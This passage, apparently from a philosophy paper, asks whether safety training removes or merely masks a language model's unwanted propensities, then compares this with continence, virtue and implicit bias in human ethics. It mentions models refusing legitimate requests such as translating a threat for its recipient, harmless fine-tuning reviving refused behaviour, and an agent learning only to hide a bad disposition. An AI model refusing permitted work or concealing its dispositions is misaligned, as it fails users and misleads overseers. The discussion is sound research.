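Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot containing more money. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, the system will choose wrongly only if its preference for red is much stronger. It may be able to compare the numbers in both cases. The researchers therefore measure propensities with questions so easy that a lack of ability is unlikely to explain a wrong answer. They found that a propensity estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and that measuring ability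 and propensity together gave better predictions than measuring either alone.

A model can also be too willing to write offensive words, in which case it will write abuse on request, or too reluctant, in which case it will refuse to translate a threatening letter for the person who received it. Developers therefore want to change how willing the model is while keeping much of its ability. Millière may be right that safety training leaves unwanted capacities in place, but this doesn't show that the tendency to use them also remains.

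A defender of the masking argument might reply that the pharmacist has no wish to poison anyone, whereas a refusal may be all that stops a language model from writing abuse on request. If harmless fine-tuning weakens the refusal, the model complies. This is a good reply, but the compliance may come from a general tendency to do what users ask, including when they ask for abuse. That would still be dangerous, but it isn't the tendency to insult people that the masking argument was meant to show.

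### The argument without the analogy

The strongest version of the argument avoids most of these objections:

1. A network shows an unwanted behaviour, and safety training stops it.
2. Later training that contains no examples of the behaviour brings it back.
3. The same later training does not produce the behaviour in a comparable network that never had it.
4. The best explanation for the difference is that the first network kept something specific to the behaviour.

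If these premises are true of a network, the safety training masked at least part of its disposition. The argument doesn't depend on what a probe can detect, or on easy retraining always uncovering a disposition the network already had. It allows for second-order dispositions, because the comparison network can be just as easy to train in general. It applies to one behaviour and one method of training at a time, so it can't show that safety training never removes anything.

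O'Brien and colleagues' experiments fit this argument best, because ordinary fine-tuning restored dangerous knowledge in models that had undergone circuit breaking but not in models trained on filtered data. However, circuit breaking differs from the usual training to refuse.

There is less evidence about propensities. Harmless fine-tuning can make models comply with requests they used to refuse, so the second premise is sometimes true of refusals. The third premise is much harder to test, because a comparison network would need to follow instructions without ever having been willing to follow harmful ones. Filtering insults out of the pre-training text doesn't produce such a network, because networks pick up rudeness easily.

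None of the four premises is about people, so this argument would be unaffected if every experiment on white bears and skinheads failed to replicate. Researchers would still need the comparison network even if all the experiments replicated perfectly.

Research on people is still a source of tests, such as measuring savings in relearning. Another test, based on the experiments on cognitive load, is whether a reasoning model refuses less reliably while keeping track of something else. If it does, that would be evidence that its refusals depend on some kind of continuing check, as human restraint seems to.

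## Whether a controlled bad propensity is a moral failing

A manager reads a job application from a man whose surname suggests he belongs to a group she grew up hearing people call lazy. She feels inclined to mark him down, notices the inclination, and gives him the mark his application deserves. The applicant loses nothing, but she is still disposed to mark such people down. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a disposition like this counts against a person who controls it.

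### Continence and virtue

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes between continence and temperance with regard to bodily pleasures. A continent person has strong, bad appetites and masters them, whereas a temperate person has no bad appetites. Neither will act against reason for the sake of pleasure, but the continent person would enjoy doing so. Aristotle also describes the profligate person, who pursues such pleasures on principle, and the incontinent person, who pursues them against their own judgement.

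All four have counterparts in hiring. A fair manager feels no inclination to mark an applicant down, while a continent one feels it but resists. An incontinent manager means to be fair but marks him down anyway, and a fourth thinks people like the applicant deserve lower marks. Someone who saw only the marks could not tell the first two managers apart.

Aristotle includes continence among the things people consider good and praiseworthy, but he ranks virtue above it. *The continence of virtue* explains that this is mainly because he thinks a misdirected desire is itself an imperfection, even if the person never acts on it, rather than because virtue involves less struggle.

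In the late 1970s, John McDowell described a continent person as weighing the attractions of acting badly against the reasons for acting well, and acting on the better reasons. For a virtuous person, the demands of virtue silence those attractions, so they don't count as reasons at all. The stereotype gives a fair manager no reason to lower the mark, so she doesn't need to weigh it against fairness. On this view, the continent manager also slightly misunderstands her situation, because she still treats the stereotype as a reason that fairness must outweigh.

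Silencing is hard to accept when acting well means losing something valuable. A soldier who stays at his post may lose his life, which is still worth having. *The continence of virtue* cites several philosophers who argue that a virtuous person should feel sorrow at such losses. McDowell can accept this, because someone can regret a loss without being tempted to avoid it. Prejudice is an easier case, since ignoring a false stereotype sacrifices nothing of value. It becomes harder if the stereotype contains some accurate information.

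### When difficulty adds to merit

Kant seems to value the struggle more. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man whose own sorrows have left him unmoved by other people's troubles, but who helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant says the man's help has genuine moral worth only when he gives it in this way. By this standard, the continent manager's mark might deserve more esteem than that of a manager who is fair because she enjoys it.

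*Temptation and Easy Virtue* warns that it is too simple to say that Aristotle saw virtue as inner harmony and Kant saw it as overcoming temptation. The paper also objects to the second view, whoever holds it, on the grounds that part of a tempted person is judging falsely, and it would be better not to. This objection applies well to prejudice, because a stereotype is partly a belief about what other people are like.

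Aristotle is also assessing a person's character, whereas Kant is assessing an action. We can admire the effort behind the continent manager's mark and still think she would be better off without the inclination.

Philippa Foot asked who shows more courage, someone who wants to run away but doesn't or someone who doesn't want to. In *Virtues and Vices*, she answers that it depends on where the difficulty comes from. Poverty makes honesty harder, so a poor man who returns a lost wallet shows more honesty than a rich man who does the same. But if the rich man is tempted to keep the wallet, the temptation shows that he isn't fully honest, and he earns no extra credit for resisting it.

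Some difficulties fall in between, such as depression that stops someone from taking any pleasure in helping others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, Foot thinks such a person needs to show more virtue to act well, but isn't necessarily more virtuous than someone who finds it easy.

The manager's stereotype is like poverty in that she acquired it from her surroundings as a child. It is also like the temptation to steal, because it affects how she regards other people, which is what fairness is about. But knowing a stereotype is different from favouring it. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, cites research by Devine and Elliot in which people with high and low levels of prejudice knew the stereotype of Black Americans equally well but differed sharply in whether they endorsed it. If the stereotype merely comes to the manager's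 mind, it is an obstacle that her society has put in her way, as poverty is. If she would be pleased to see the applicant confirm it, she is more like the rich man tempted by the wallet.

What she does about the inclination over time also matters. *The continence of virtue* argues that virtue differs from continence only in degree, and is what continence becomes after long practice. It describes two men, Jim and Jack, who would each rather stay in bed than keep a promise to drive their mother to a hospital visit. Both get up, but Jim is content to overcome such temptations as they arise, while Jack wants to become someone who keeps his promises gladly. The low-prejudice participants who showed no rebound after suppressing a stereotype may once have been like Jack. If so, the continent manager would be more at fault for being content just to control her inclination than for having it.

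### The cost of knowing a stereotype

Gendler argues that living in a society organised around racial categories makes even people who sincerely reject those categories know less or think less well. They can either remain ignorant of how jobs, income or crime vary by race, which makes some of their judgements less accurate, or learn these facts and then spend mental effort controlling the associations that come with them.

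She illustrates the first cost with an example from a CIA handbook. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked his plane. In tests he identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. The probability that he is right is

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29, or about 41%.

Someone who ignored how common each kind of plane was would say 80%.

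Gendler's evidence for the second cost comes from experiments by Jennifer Richeson and colleagues. White students who had taken an Implicit Association Test talked to a Black or a White experimenter. They then named the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, a task that requires self-control. On average, they did worse after talking to a Black experimenter, and those with the strongest negative associations did worst. Gendler concludes that they had used up mental resources controlling their associations.

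Richeson's participants may instead have been anxious about seeming prejudiced, which could be just as distracting. The general idea that using self-control temporarily exhausts it is also poorly supported. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported a replication in 23 laboratories that found almost no such effect, though with different tasks. Richeson's results suggest that these conversations tired some people, but they are weaker evidence that suppression was the reason.

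Madva (2016), in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, rejects the choice between ignorance and suppression. Nobody needs to know everything, so having less information matters only if it gets in the way of a worthwhile aim. People who want to be fair need to know about stereotypes to recognise when an employer has turned someone down because of one. But they don't need the stereotype to come to mind whenever they meet a member of the group. Madva thinks the problem is that this knowledge is too accessible, and the remedy is to make it come to mind only when relevant.

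One of Gendler's examples supports him. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Gendler points out that the woman had taken account of base rates, since nearly all the club's attendants were Black and very few members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin told her, and he was wearing a suit. In a calculation like the pilot's, his clothes would have outweighed the base rate. The stereotype seems to have come to mind so readily that she overlooked this better evidence.

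Madva suggests that people can make stereotypes less accessible with plans of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". He cites a study by Mendoza and colleagues in which people played a game that required them to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Players of this game tend to shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men. Those in the study showed less of this bias after forming the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!", which directs attention to the object in the man's hand. Carrying out such plans takes little effort, so Madva doesn't think they have the drawbacks of suppression.

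He doesn't claim that they cure prejudice. The game has one relevant cue that players know in advance, whereas a job application contains dozens. Still, the proposal would change what the continent manager should aim for. If suppression makes a stereotype more accessible, as some of the rebound experiments suggest, it could worsen what Madva thinks she needs to improve. She would do better to decide beforehand what to look for in an application.

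The case is harder when the stereotype seems relevant. Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people whether an insurance executive should charge more to insure homes in three towns where fires and break-ins damaged 10% of houses a year than in three towns where they damaged less than 1%. People generally accepted higher prices until they learned that most residents of the riskier towns were Black. Gendler sees this as refusing to use relevant information for reasons unrelated to truth.

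Madva replies that the researchers never told participants what the executive was trying to achieve. Once the question mentioned race, participants may have thought they were supposed to say how to avoid adding to an injustice, and for that purpose equal prices might be the right answer. He says the real test would be whether people told to maximise profit still ignored the risk. Without that test, the study doesn't show that fairness requires irrationality. But his reply doesn't remove the conflict for an executive who wants both profit and fairness, and he accepts that ethics and knowledge may sometimes really conflict.

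Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, goes further, arguing that avoiding automatic stereotyping is often better for accuracy as well as fairness, even when the stereotype reflects a real difference between groups.

### Responsibility for implicit bias

The manager in the opening example notices her inclination, but many people may not notice theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* gives Greenwald and Banaji's original definition of implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people fail to identify, or misidentify, when they look inward. An attitude is hard to suppress deliberately if the person doesn't know about it.

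Jennifer Saul argued in 2013 that nobody should blame people for biases they are unaware of and have only because they live in a biased culture. Learning about a bias doesn't immediately give someone control over it. But Saul allowed that people may deserve blame if they know they are probably biased and do nothing about it.

Jules Holroyd doubts that lack of awareness or control generally excuses people. A manager who can't stop a stereotype from affecting her can still ask a colleague to remove the names from applications. Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly add that what people ought to know depends partly on their role and the information available. Someone who hires people for a living has less excuse than others for not knowing the research on bias.

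Other philosophers ask whether an implicit bias belongs to a person's character. Neil Levy thinks such biases are usually too poorly connected with the rest of a person's attitudes to express who she is. Michael Brownstein thinks they can reflect what she cares about, even if she disowns them. Robin Zheng separates this question from whether a person must answer for the results of her bias. A manager whose bias led her to misjudge an applicant might owe him an apology and a second look at his application, even if the mistake revealed no fault in her character.

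These positions are closer on the continent manager than on people who are unaware of their bias. She knows about her inclination and can do something about it, so she can't plead ignorance if she gives in. For the same reason, she deserves credit when she resists. Levy and Brownstein would still disagree about whether the inclination itself reflects badly on her.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

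In the cases so far, the person's principles have been better than her inclinations. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses a case where they are worse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but loses his resolve when Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave-hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white.

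Huck concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing. In Aristotle's terms, he looks incontinent because he acts against his own judgement. He tried to suppress his sympathy for Jim, and it is a good thing that he failed.

Bennett stresses that all of Huck's arguments support his conscience. Miss Watson, who legally owns Jim, has never harmed Huck, and Huck can't think of any principle that would justify betraying her. He only feels sick at the thought of turning Jim in. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) points out that this makes his good deed a victory of irrationality over reason.

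Nomy Arpaly disagrees that Huck acts irrationally. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being through the time they have spent together, although he never puts this into words. He is responding to the facts that make it wrong to betray Jim, so he deserves praise even though he believes he is acting badly. A boy who let Jim go because he couldn't be bothered to paddle ashore would deserve no praise. Other philosophers object that Huck can't earn moral praise without believing that he ought to help. That seems too strict, because many kind people act without first forming a belief about their duty.

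Bennett's second example is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to S.S. generals, Himmler praised them for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". He thought it was glorious to kill despite one's sympathies, and weak to get rid of them. According to Bennett, Himmler suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result, which his own physician attributed to an inner division.

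Himmler and the manager each master an inclination for the sake of a principle, but Foot's account of courage explains why we needn't admire both. Philosophy, et cetera's *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) quotes her comparison between a virtue and a poison. Just as a poison doesn't act as a poison everywhere, courage "is not operating as a virtue" when a murderer uses it for bad ends. The same can be said of self-control, so the moral value of suppressing an inclination depends on whether the standard it serves is good.

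The value of inner harmony also depends on the standard a person's desires agree with. Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, held that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saved will rejoice at the sight of it. He apparently felt little sympathy to conflict with this belief. If harmony were good in itself, he would have been better than a preacher who held the same belief but had to force himself to ignore his pity. Aristotle avoids this conclusion because he thinks a virtuous person's desires must agree with right reason, not just with her own principles.

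It is harder to tell whether one's own standard is good. As Bennett says, nobody can coherently accept a set of moral principles and also call it bad. But people can suspect that some of their principles are mistaken without knowing which, and they can test them against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen's principles were tested this way by his experience of the First World War, which turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into almost a pacifist. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may have to hand the child over, however sorry she feels.

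When a suppressed feeling keeps coming back, it can be hard to tell why. Its return might mean that a prejudice has survived, as with the manager, or that the principle behind the suppression is wrong, as with Huck. It can help to ask what the feeling responds to. Huck's sympathy comes from knowing Jim well, whereas the manager's inclination comes from a surname and would probably weaken if she knew more about the applicant.

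### Morality learned from the bottom up

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen apply Aristotle's ideas to machines in *Moral Machines* (2009), but they focus more on how people acquire virtue than on how people control bad desires. Aristotle thought people become virtuous through practice, and Wallach and Allen see a resemblance to how neural networks learn. This makes virtue a natural aim for the bottom-up approach to machine ethics.

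But they also think bottom-up learning works best when the machine has one clear goal, which is rare in moral life. They therefore favour combining it with principles that designers supply from the top down. Virtues suit this combination because designers can describe them in advance and the machine can learn from experience how to apply them.

*Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* proposes, more specifically, that artificial agents develop virtues by playing role-playing games full of moral dilemmas. Its inspirations include *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border inspector and often has to give up something to do the right thing. The games would give an agent the practice that Aristotle recommends, but good choices in a game wouldn't show whether the agent had lost a bad disposition or only learned when to hide it.
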